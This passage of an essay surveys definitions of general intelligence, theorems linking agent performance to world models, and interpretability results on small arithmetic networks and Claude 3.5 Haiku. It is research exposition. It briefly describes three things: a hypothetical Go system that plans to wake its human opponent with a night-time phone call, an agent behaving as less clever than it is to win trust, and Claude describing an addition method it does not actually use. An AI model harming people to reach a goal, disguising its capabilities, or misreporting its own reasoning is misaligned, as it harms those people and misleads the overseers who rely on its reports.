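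On this account, general intelligence is the ability to learn models of many domains and make plans that span several of them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plans only within the game. A more general system with the same goal might discover that its opponent is a person, that people play worse when they are tired, and that a phone call at night would wake this opponent. To make this plan, the system must understand telephones, sleep, people and Go.

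This suggests why range could grow faster than knowledge. If a plan draws on four domains, a system that understands five domains has five possible combinations to choose from, while one that understands ten has 210. Most of these combinations will be worthless, so the numbers don't measure ability, but doubling the domains much more than doubles the opportunities.

How far general ability extends depends on how many subproblems tasks share. In Yudkowsky's example, skill at driving blue cars carries over to red ones because nearly all the work is the same. At the other extreme, playing noughts and crosses does not require a fully general mind. He accepts that specialised methods sometimes win, and notes that superhuman Go did not require general AI, although some people had seriously predicted that it would. The real disagreements are about cases in between, such as whether a system that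 is superb at engineering would be close to understanding human psychology.

Yudkowsky thinks we tend to underestimate how much tasks overlap, because we see the surface of a task and not the mental work behind it. On this view, each discovery about the brain should reveal more that tasks have in common. This seems too confident, since progress in Go showed that the game required less general ability than people had expected.

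Another difficulty is that an agent's solution to a subproblem in one task may not work in another task that shares the subproblem. A network trained only on pictures of blue cars, for example, might find its own bonnet in the camera image by looking for blue, and then fail in a red car. The two tasks overlap at Marr's top level, which describes the problem to be solved, but whether an agent benefits from the overlap depends on the method it has learned.

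### Pigeons, feathers and flight

Yudkowsky uses flight to explain why he isn't looking for g, the general factor in human test scores. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up. Measuring many pigeons to find a common factor in their speed and turning would be a poor way to start, even if the factor predicted each bird's performance very well.

The analogy is persuasive because every healthy pigeon has wings, so wings explain none of the differences between pigeons, even though they explain most of the difference between a pigeon and a brick. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* gives a biological reason to expect the same of the mind. Suppose an eye needs five parts, each part depends on a separate gene, and each gene occurs in 20% of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A complicated organ can therefore spread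 only if nearly everyone has nearly all its parts, so the mental machinery that matters most should vary least between people.

Some differences between individuals do reveal cognitive structure, however. Yudkowsky cites research on patients who had lost the ability to recognise faces and also had trouble with other kinds of fine visual expertise, which suggests that both abilities depend on the same machinery. Ordinary variation among healthy people would probably not have shown this connection.

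Marr also used birds to warn against the opposite mistake. He said trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. The details of feathers make sense only once we understand from aerodynamics what wings have to achieve.

Yudkowsky also warns that defining intelligence by a mechanism makes the definition theory-laden: it depends on a theory that could be wrong. If we defined intelligence as five-level deliberation, and psychologists then discovered that people think in some other way, people would not count as intelligent. He prefers to begin with what needs explaining, which is the enormous variety of human achievements outside the range of instinct, and to treat any mechanism as a hypothesis about it. Definitions based on performance therefore remain important, because they identify what a structural account has to explain.

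### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different set of parts in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which he describes as a position paper rather than a technical one. The design has six modules, and LeCun briefly described the function of each in a presentation that April. The last column applies the modules to the playground slide from Legg and Hutter's theory, where resting gives a small reward now and climbing gives a much larger one a step later.

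| Module | Job | At the bottom of the slide |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimate the state of the world | Recognise that the agent is at the bottom |
| World model | Predict future states | Predict that climbing leads to the top and then to a ride down |
| Cost | Calculate "discomfort" | Give a ride down a much lower cost than a rest |
| Short-term memory | Store states and their costs | Keep a record of recent rests and rides |
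| Actor | Find the best sequence of actions | Choose climbing and sliding over resting twice |
| Configurator | Set up the other modules for the task | Direct them all towards the slide |

The cost module consists of a fixed intrinsic cost and a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, according to course material from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college. If the critic has learned that the top of the slide leads to low cost, the actor can choose to climb after looking only one step ahead. Otherwise, the actor has to look two steps ahead to find that climbing is better.

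According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design assumes that every module is differentiable. The system can therefore calculate how a small change in a module's input would change the final cost, and pass that information back to earlier modules. An actor controlling a robot arm could then improve a rough plan by adjusting each movement in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, without trying every possible plan.

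For the slide, this account does what a structural account should. None of the first five modules can look ahead alone, but together they can, and we can say what would go wrong if any one of them were missing. Without the world model, for instance, the actor could compare only immediate costs.

LeCun's design is much like Yudkowsky's in that both rely on simulating the world instead of storing facts about it. But Yudkowsky's levels describe how thoughts form from simpler material, while LeCun's modules work side by side and exchange information. LeCun also leaves much more of the content to learning.

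Researchers have made the most progress on the world model. LeCun's method for building one, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of a scene and ignores most of its pixels. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a theorem giving conditions under which a version of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its input. It also reports a test on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The learned description accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, but never more than 50% when the data came from goal-directed movement.

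That result matters for the whole design because it shows that the modules can interfere with each other, which a list of modules wouldn't have revealed. An actor that pursues its goal efficiently visits few other positions, so the world model has poor data to learn from.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the world model and the choice of actions together, whereas earlier systems added the controller afterwards. The model can act directly, or it can sample several actions and use its own predictions to pick one. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA systems, and on 46.2% of tasks with many steps, compared with 10.9%. It also planned 32 times faster. There is now good evidence that these parts of the design can work.

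The configurator, by contrast, is hardly simpler than general intelligence itself, because it has to work out what an unfamiliar task requires and prepare perception, prediction and goals to suit it. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* calls it the key module that lets one architecture handle many different tasks, but that is the ability the account was supposed to derive. If we apply McDermott's test and call the module G0034, very little of the explanation is left. LeCun acknowledges the limits of his proposal in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, where he compares it to saying that we need to build rockets and giving the basic principles, without the details of how to build them.

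### No agreed list of traits

Yudkowsky's account has five levels and LeCun's has six modules, and hardly any of the names match. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* offers five other descriptions of general intelligence. It could be the ability to cope with any environment, generate rules of thumb for new situations, find relevant knowledge in a world model, adjust one's actions to stay aimed at a goal, or stay on track across many settings. The essay treats these as descriptions of a single component, which a system either has or lacks. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, by contrast, blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence.

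The essay supports its all-or-nothing view with an analogy to Turing-completeness, the property of being able to run any computation given enough time and memory. A programming language either has this property or doesn't. But the property is very easy to obtain. Even BF, the eight-symbol language that Legg and Veness used, has it, and nobody would call BF intelligent. Intelligence seems to depend on finding a good solution in a reasonable time, an ability that comes in degrees.

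Ngo doesn't claim to know which simpler traits make up general intelligence. In a 2022 interview with Filan, he called it a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that researchers know roughly what it looks like but have no settled theory of it. He described three approaches to generality: coping with many environments, learning from few examples, and acting coherently for weeks or months. He thought they were connected because an agent can't rely on memorised rules for any of them. He also considered real reasoning necessary for general intelligence, but suspected that explicit reasoning might be a special kind of pattern matching, so even the boundary between these traits is uncertain.

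The approach may still work even though researchers disagree about which traits belong on the list. A mechanic can divide a car engine into pistons, valves and spark plugs, or into the stages of intake, compression, combustion and exhaust, and both descriptions are correct. Perhaps some of the lists also describe the same system in different ways. To find out, researchers would need descriptions of the traits precise enough to predict what happens when a part of the system fails, and nobody has written one for most of the proposed traits.

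### Linch and Ngo on what a definition should do

In 2021, Ngo and Linch, the commenter who had raised the example of the child and the matrices, debated which of the two kinds of definition to use. Linch objected that Legg and Hutter's definition makes intelligence beneficial by definition. If "more intelligent" means "more successful across environments", nobody can discover whether, or when, intelligence helps. Linch wanted a definition that left this as an empirical question.

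Linch gave an example in which strategy A always earns 10, B always loses 10 and C always earns 20. An agent might choose B because it has thought harder than an agent that settles for A, noticing one more consideration but missing the next. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the agent that chooses B is less intelligent than one that chooses A or C, however sophisticated its reasoning. Ngo was willing to accept this. If extra memory or computing power made an agent do worse across a fair range of environments, he would say that a usually valuable trait had made the agent less intelligent.

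Linch then suggested a more realistic case, an agent that gains trust by proving that it is less clever. Suppose a partner will share a profitable deal only with an agent that can't work out how to cheat. A simple agent gets the deal and earns 10, while a clever one earns nothing. On a separate puzzle, the simple agent earns 2 and the clever one 8. With equal weights, the simple agent averages 6 and the clever one 4. If the deal counts for only a quarter of the total, these averages are reversed. Which agent is more intelligent under a behavioural definition therefore depends on the weights, whereas the clever agent is always more intelligent under a definition based on the ability to think ahead.

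Ngo liked this example and agreed that the two kinds of definition could differ in important ways. Strictly speaking, Legg and Hutter's universal measure can't represent Linch's case, because in their framework an environment's responses can depend only on what the agent has done, not directly on how clever it is. The partner could judge the agent by its past behaviour, but a clever agent could then behave exactly like the simple one and get the deal too.

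Linch is therefore right that if intelligence is defined as average success, it helps on average by definition. But an agent could have high average success across all computable environments and still do badly in the particular world it lives in, so whether universal intelligence is useful in our world is an empirical question.

Ngo's main claim was that a cognitive definition, based on processes such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful than a behavioural one even if both ranked every possible agent in the same order. The two rankings can't be identical, because a lookup table that copies everything a planner does gets the planner's score on any behavioural measure, but a definition that requires planning has to rank the table lower. The claim makes more sense if restricted to agents that somebody could build, which excludes the table because it would be too large.

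If, among those agents, the ones that look further ahead always score higher, then ranking them by score or by lookahead gives the same order. But an engineer could also use the cognitive definition to decide what to improve, while the score would only show afterwards whether the change had worked. Similarly, a thermometer and the average energy of the particles put samples of a gas in the same order, but we need the particles to explain why the gas heats up when a piston compresses it. Linch was left unsure whether the two of them disagreed, but still thought the most interesting cases were those where the rankings differ.

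Ngo's claim seems right, provided the cognitive definition comes with a theory connecting the traits to performance. Legg and Veness knew every part of MC-AIXI, the practical approximation of AIXI they tested, and could change its settings. They still had to run it on thousands of sampled programs to find out how much each setting mattered.

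## Mathematical links between performance and structure

A theory can connect an agent's traits to its scores in two ways. It can start from good performance and prove that any agent performing that well must have a certain structure, or it can start from simple skills and derive the performance. Researchers have tried both and proved more with the first approach, but they have proved less about agents' internal structure than the titles of their papers suggest.

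### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove the claim in their title. A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators always respond to a given state in the same way.

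To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes heats a cold room and sometimes does nothing, with different results. It could lower the entropy by producing the more common result more often, so it is not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them.

The title claims much more than this. A thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm counts as a model because its actions match the room's states, but it can't predict the temperature an hour from now. If a room stays at 20 degrees by itself, a regulator that never does anything also counts. So does a heater stuck on that always brings the room to 40 degrees, because the outcome is perfectly predictable. Conant and Ashby also admit that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but dismiss these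 as unnecessarily complex.

Later writers have criticized these results harshly. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading ever attached to a mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of an internal model also fits systems that use none. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the good regulator theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that does cover every good regulator, but the model may be trivial, and it is part of an observer's chosen description of the system.

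### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use a much stricter definition of a model. A causal model records which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it can predict what happens if somebody changes one of them. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned such a model if it keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings.

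Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and taking it is the better choice exactly when the chance of rain is above 50%. We want to know the natural chance of rain, p, but can observe only the agent's choices. We tell the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is then q + (1 − q)p. We raise q from zero until the agent starts taking the umbrella. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2.

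To test whether clouds cause rain, we repeat the search with clouds forced to be present. If the agent now switches at q = 0.2, the chance of rain under forced clouds is 0.375, so clouds raise it. The general proof works the same way, reconstructing the causal model from the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best choice switches. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that controls its payoff despite disturbances must know what influences the payoff, what influences those influences, and so on.

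The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. It recovers only variables that influence the payoff, and in rare cases it can't recover even these. For example, it can't recover a variable that changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average, because such a variable doesn't affect the agent's choices.

No real agent always chooses perfectly, so Richens and Everitt allow some regret, meaning that the agent's expected payoff under each change may fall short of the best possible by up to δ. When δ is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit the weakest causal links. They also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

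*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves tools around. A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires an agent to do well under every local change and every mixture of them, which is far more than coping with the changes that happen to occur.

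### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

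A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The regret bound requires that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

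Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent different goals and watch its first move can estimate every transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it meets that standard on goals of depth about 1,800, its choices can still be used to estimate p to within 0.05.

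### A machine with two buttons

Suppose a machine is either on or off and has a green button and a red button. When it is on, either button turns it off. When it is off, red does nothing and green turns it on with probability p. The machine starts on, and we offer the agent two ways to succeed:

- Press green first. The agent then succeeds if its next ten green presses from the off state turn the machine on at most k times.
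- Press red first. The agent then succeeds if those ten presses turn the machine on more than k times.

The first press always turns the machine off, so choosing a button only commits the agent to one of the two bets. If p is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
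| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

We don't know p, but we can watch an optimal agent change from red to green at k = 3. That happens only if p is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and the simplest estimate is 3/10. More presses would narrow the range.

The regret bound limits how far the switch can move. If the agent pressed green at k = 2, it would succeed 38% of the time. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 56% of the time, so it can't make this mistake. With δ = 0.4, it needs to succeed only 37% of the time, so it might switch at k = 2, and we would estimate p as 0.2.

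*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gets better estimates from simpler goals. We could ask the agent to bet on either one success or an unbroken run of failures. If the chance of success, p, is 30%, then three failures in a row have a chance of 34% and four have a chance of 24%. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, and one success to four failures. Those two choices place p between 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

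An agent that optimises only the next step doesn't reveal p. If the machine is off and the agent wants it on, green is better than red whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. The agent only needs to know which action is best, not how good it is. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, no procedure can bound a transition probability using only the choices of an agent that is optimal for next-step goals.

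Even agents with deep goals may not know about rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, an optimal agent asked about 100 attempts will bet that it never happens, just as it would if the event were impossible. An agent could therefore satisfy the regret bound up to that depth without knowing that the event can happen.

### What the choices reveal about the inside

The theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information in a world model, but not that any part of the agent makes predictions. Richens and colleagues accept this, saying they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is safer than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model.

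For the bets in the table, a card that reads "red for k = 0, 1 or 2, otherwise green" does as well as any agent. The card carries information about p, because its instructions would be wrong if p were 0.6. But it doesn't simulate anything, because whoever wrote it had already worked out which bet to make for each k.

Block's table of replies raises the same problem on a larger scale. The theorem applies to any rule that satisfies the regret bound, including a stored list, but such a list may be too large to exist. The two-button machine has four combinations of state and button, so a sub-goal could specify any of 16 sets of combinations. That makes 16³, or 4,096, sequences of three sub-goals, even if we ignore differences in timing. A goal can accept any selection of these sequences, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ways to write a goal, more than 10¹²⁰⁰.

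Like Block's table, a list with a separate entry for each of those goals would be too large to exist. But the proof uses only about n of the goals, and a short card can cover those. The case for a mechanism inside the agent therefore depends on its competence across a huge range of goals and its limited memory, and the theorem doesn't require either.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents trained on 500 steps of experience, the average error stayed near 0.16 regardless of goal depth. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200. All the agents, though, were built with an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the method can find a model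 that is already there, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about agents built without one.

How much information a policy contains about the environment depends heavily on the number of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, its policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, which is very little for an environment that takes 1,900 separate probabilities to describe.

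### Whether real agents meet the conditions

Real agents can do well on most goals but fail completely on a few. A single complete failure makes δ equal to 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Every agent in the experiment failed completely on some goals, but the method still recovered a good model when average regret was low.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for average regret. With one convenient choice of constants, and leaving out a term that soon becomes negligible, the average error is at most

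1.7/√n + 1.5 × average regret

where n is the number of attempts in each bet. This condition is more realistic but the guarantee is weaker, because the second part doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. An average regret of 4% allows an average error of 0.06 at any depth.

Nayebi and Cifuentes both cover agents that choose partly at random. Cifuentes has to assume that δ is below one half, because an agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

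It is much less clear that real agents are competent at the goals these theorems require. Hardly anyone asks a robot to make a machine start at most three times in ten, and Harwood and colleagues call such goals unnatural. A system might be excellent at everything its users want and still be poor at these goals. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also fails when actions are irreversible, such as breaking a vase. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

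Agents also rarely see the whole state of their environment. Two results from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the transition probabilities can still be recovered, because they use different goals. Cifuentes proves that they can, while Nayebi explains that they may not be. Cifuentes defines success by the true states, even if the agent can't see them. For example, a blindfolded agent at the two-button machine could press buttons at random until it had made ten green presses from the off state. With no time limit, this works as well as any other strategy, but the agent still needs to know p to choose its first press, even though it would never find out whether it had succeeded. If success depended only on what the agent could observe, a blindfolded agent wouldn't need to know p.

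Nayebi uses observable tests to derive a requirement on memory. Suppose two histories lead to situations that look identical, but a test will succeed with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret is 37.5% whichever way it bets. Any agent with lower regret must therefore have stored something that distinguishes the two histories.

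This comes closer to a conclusion about structure than results about policies do, because it limits what the agent's internal state can be. It leaves the form of the memory open, though, since a complete recording of the past would also meet the requirement. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines an agent's memory rather than its policy. Goyal and Yadav show in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that if an experimenter can keep restarting the environment, the agent's choices reveal a model of how its observations respond to its actions.

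### From single skills to combinations

Other theories work in the opposite direction, deriving an agent's performance from its skills. For language models, these theories usually try to explain the prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Developers have found that this loss falls smoothly and predictably as model size and the amount of training data increase. These regularities, called scaling laws, don't show which tasks a model can do.

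Arora and Goyal (2023) connect performance to structure in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* by assuming that each piece of text draws on a random combination of several basic skills. They measure a model's competence at a skill by how well it handles the texts that use that skill.

A small example shows part of the reasoning. Suppose there are four skills and six texts, one for each pair of skills, and a model fails on one text. Its failure rate over texts is one in six. Each of the two skills in that text has a failure rate of one in three, and the other two skills have a rate of zero, so the average over skills is also one in six. One of the six pairs fails, so the average over pairs is one in six too. On average, then, the model is as competent at pairs as at single skills. But the failures at pairs are more concentrated, because the worst pair fails every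 time, while the worst skill fails a third of the time.

Arora and Goyal use the randomness of the combinations to show that only a limited number of skills, or groups of skills, can be much worse than average. In their analysis, halving the loss gives pairs of skills the same guarantee that single skills had before. Models therefore become competent at complex skills and simple ones at similar scales. This is surprising because a thousand skills can form more than eight trillion groups of five, far too many for a model to practise each one.

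The theory doesn't identify the basic skills or explain how a network acquires them. It also takes the scaling laws from experiment, so it assumes that models will do well on new text overall and derives only how that success is distributed across skills. Its most doubtful assumption seems to be that skills combine at random. Legal vocabulary usually appears with formal grammar and seldom with slapstick, and a model that handles the usual combinations might fail at the rare ones.

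In Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, a model must write a few sentences on a given topic that display several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor and a particular logical fallacy. With about 100 skills and 100 topics, there are more than seven billion possible requests for five skills, and GPT-4 could fulfil some of them. This is good evidence that models can combine skills in new ways, but weaker evidence for Arora and Goyal's explanation, because other theories also predict this ability.

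*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models* (2024) offers one such theory. It treats skills as points in a network and links two skills once the model can combine them. A model can do a task if a chain of links connects all the skills the task requires. In a large random network, a big connected cluster forms only once skills average more than one link each, and it then grows quickly. With an average of 1.5 links, the cluster contains 58% of the skills, and the chance that five random skills all belong to it is about 7%. With three links, it contains 94% of the skills, and that chance rises to 74%. On this account, the ability to do a complex task can appear suddenly, though tasks that mix skills of different levels should improve more smoothly. A chain of links may not be enough, since someone who can combine French with cookery and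 cookery with chemistry can't necessarily discuss chemistry in French.

### Smooth curves from discrete skills

Individual abilities sometimes seem to appear abruptly as models grow, while the overall loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain both by supposing that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, which a network either has or lacks. They assume that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that frequency of use follows a power law, with a few quanta used very often and a great many used rarely.

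To see how this produces a smooth curve, suppose each prediction needs one quantum, and the k-th most common quantum is needed in a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of cases. The most common is needed half the time, the next a sixth of the time, and the next a twelfth. A network that has learned the n most common quanta fails in 1/(n + 1) of cases.

| Quanta learned | Share of predictions that fail |
|---|---|
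| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold increase in knowledge cuts failures to about a tenth, which is a power law. Learning the 50th quantum affects only one prediction in 2,550, too few to make a noticeable difference to the overall failure rate. But on a test that needs only that quantum, learning it would raise the score from 0% to 100%.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on artificial datasets, where they could control the quanta. For real language models, they had to infer the quanta by grouping predictions that seemed to need the same skill. They did this using the models' gradients, which show how training on a piece of text would change the network. The sizes of the groups roughly followed a power law that matched the observed scaling of the loss. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, and it depends on each group corresponding to a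 separate skill.

Later theory supports one of the assumptions and casts doubt on another. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a mathematical model of how data forms clusters, so Michaud and colleagues may not need to assume it. But the paper also suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, instead of finishing one before starting the next. The total loss can fall smoothly either way, so researchers can't tell which is happening from loss curves alone. They would have to track individual skills during training and see whether each one improves suddenly or gradually.

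## What is found inside trained networks

Theorems about world models start from an agent's choices, but very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which mechanism it uses. They can read and change every number in a network they have trained, but a large network has billions of these numbers, all unlabeled.

### Probes, interventions and circuit tracing

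Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A series of layers then updates these lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers process each token separately. At the end, the network calculates a score for every possible next token.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a network has learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. A researcher records its activations at thousands of points in these games, notes what was on one square at each point, and looks for a weighted sum of the activations that correctly predicts what was on the square. If the same sum also works on new games, the activations contain information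 about that square.

The network may still not use the information. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank, but pushing the needle up won't take the car any further. To test whether the network uses a pattern of activations, researchers intervene by deleting or replacing it and checking whether the output changes. If changing "black disc" to "white disc" changes the predicted moves as the rules require, the network was very probably using the pattern.

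Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map the steps a network takes from a question to its answer. Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because they usually respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 methods paper from Anthropic, therefore replaces part of the network with a component that is easier to interpret. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers run a prompt through this replacement model, calculate how strongly each feature affected the others and the answer, and discard the weak links. They then group features with similar meanings to get a readable diagram. Because the diagram describes the replacement model, they also intervene on the original network to check whether it responds as the diagram predicts.

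### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanations are of small networks that do one kind of arithmetic. One example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking.

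Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives every candidate answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on a circle. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

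A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37, which scores 1 on the circle with k = 14, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 45 averages only 0.28, while 37 still scores 1.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues also found that the mechanism formed gradually during training, before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers. A sudden rise in a score can therefore hide gradual learning, which matters for theories that explain such jumps by skills a network either has or lacks.

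A different network can do the same sums by another method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was held constant, using 59 numbers. Both networks put the numbers on circles. The standard network added the two numbers' angles, a method the paper calls the Clock. The constant-attention network averaged the two numbers' positions and identified which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in, a method the paper calls the Pizza.

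An ordinary clock face shows why the Pizza method works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 each add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints lie on the line between 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

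A tester who recorded only right and wrong answers could give both networks full marks and miss the difference between them, which appears in the scores behind the answers. The correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two inputs are in the Pizza network, but hardly at all in the Clock network. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switch sharply from one method to the other as their width and attention strength vary, and that some use methods more complicated than either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract procedure behind these different circuits.

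Sometimes a mechanism looks complicated only because researchers have described it badly. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to need every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. With numbers that wrap around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. Once the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies matter.

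### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model already in commercial use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report what they found when the model added 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
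- The other path works out the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The estimate was off by 3, but it only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. If this is how the model generally adds, its wrong answers should often be off by exactly ten.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the network again during this exchange and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its description is therefore poor evidence of its mechanism, even though the answer is right and the method it describes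 works.

The same last-digit feature appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active, and the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's idea that very different-looking tasks can share subproblems. The explanation is incomplete because the researchers don't know how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

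The researchers also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But Dallas also had direct links to Austin, so the model seems to reason and use a remembered shortcut at the same time.

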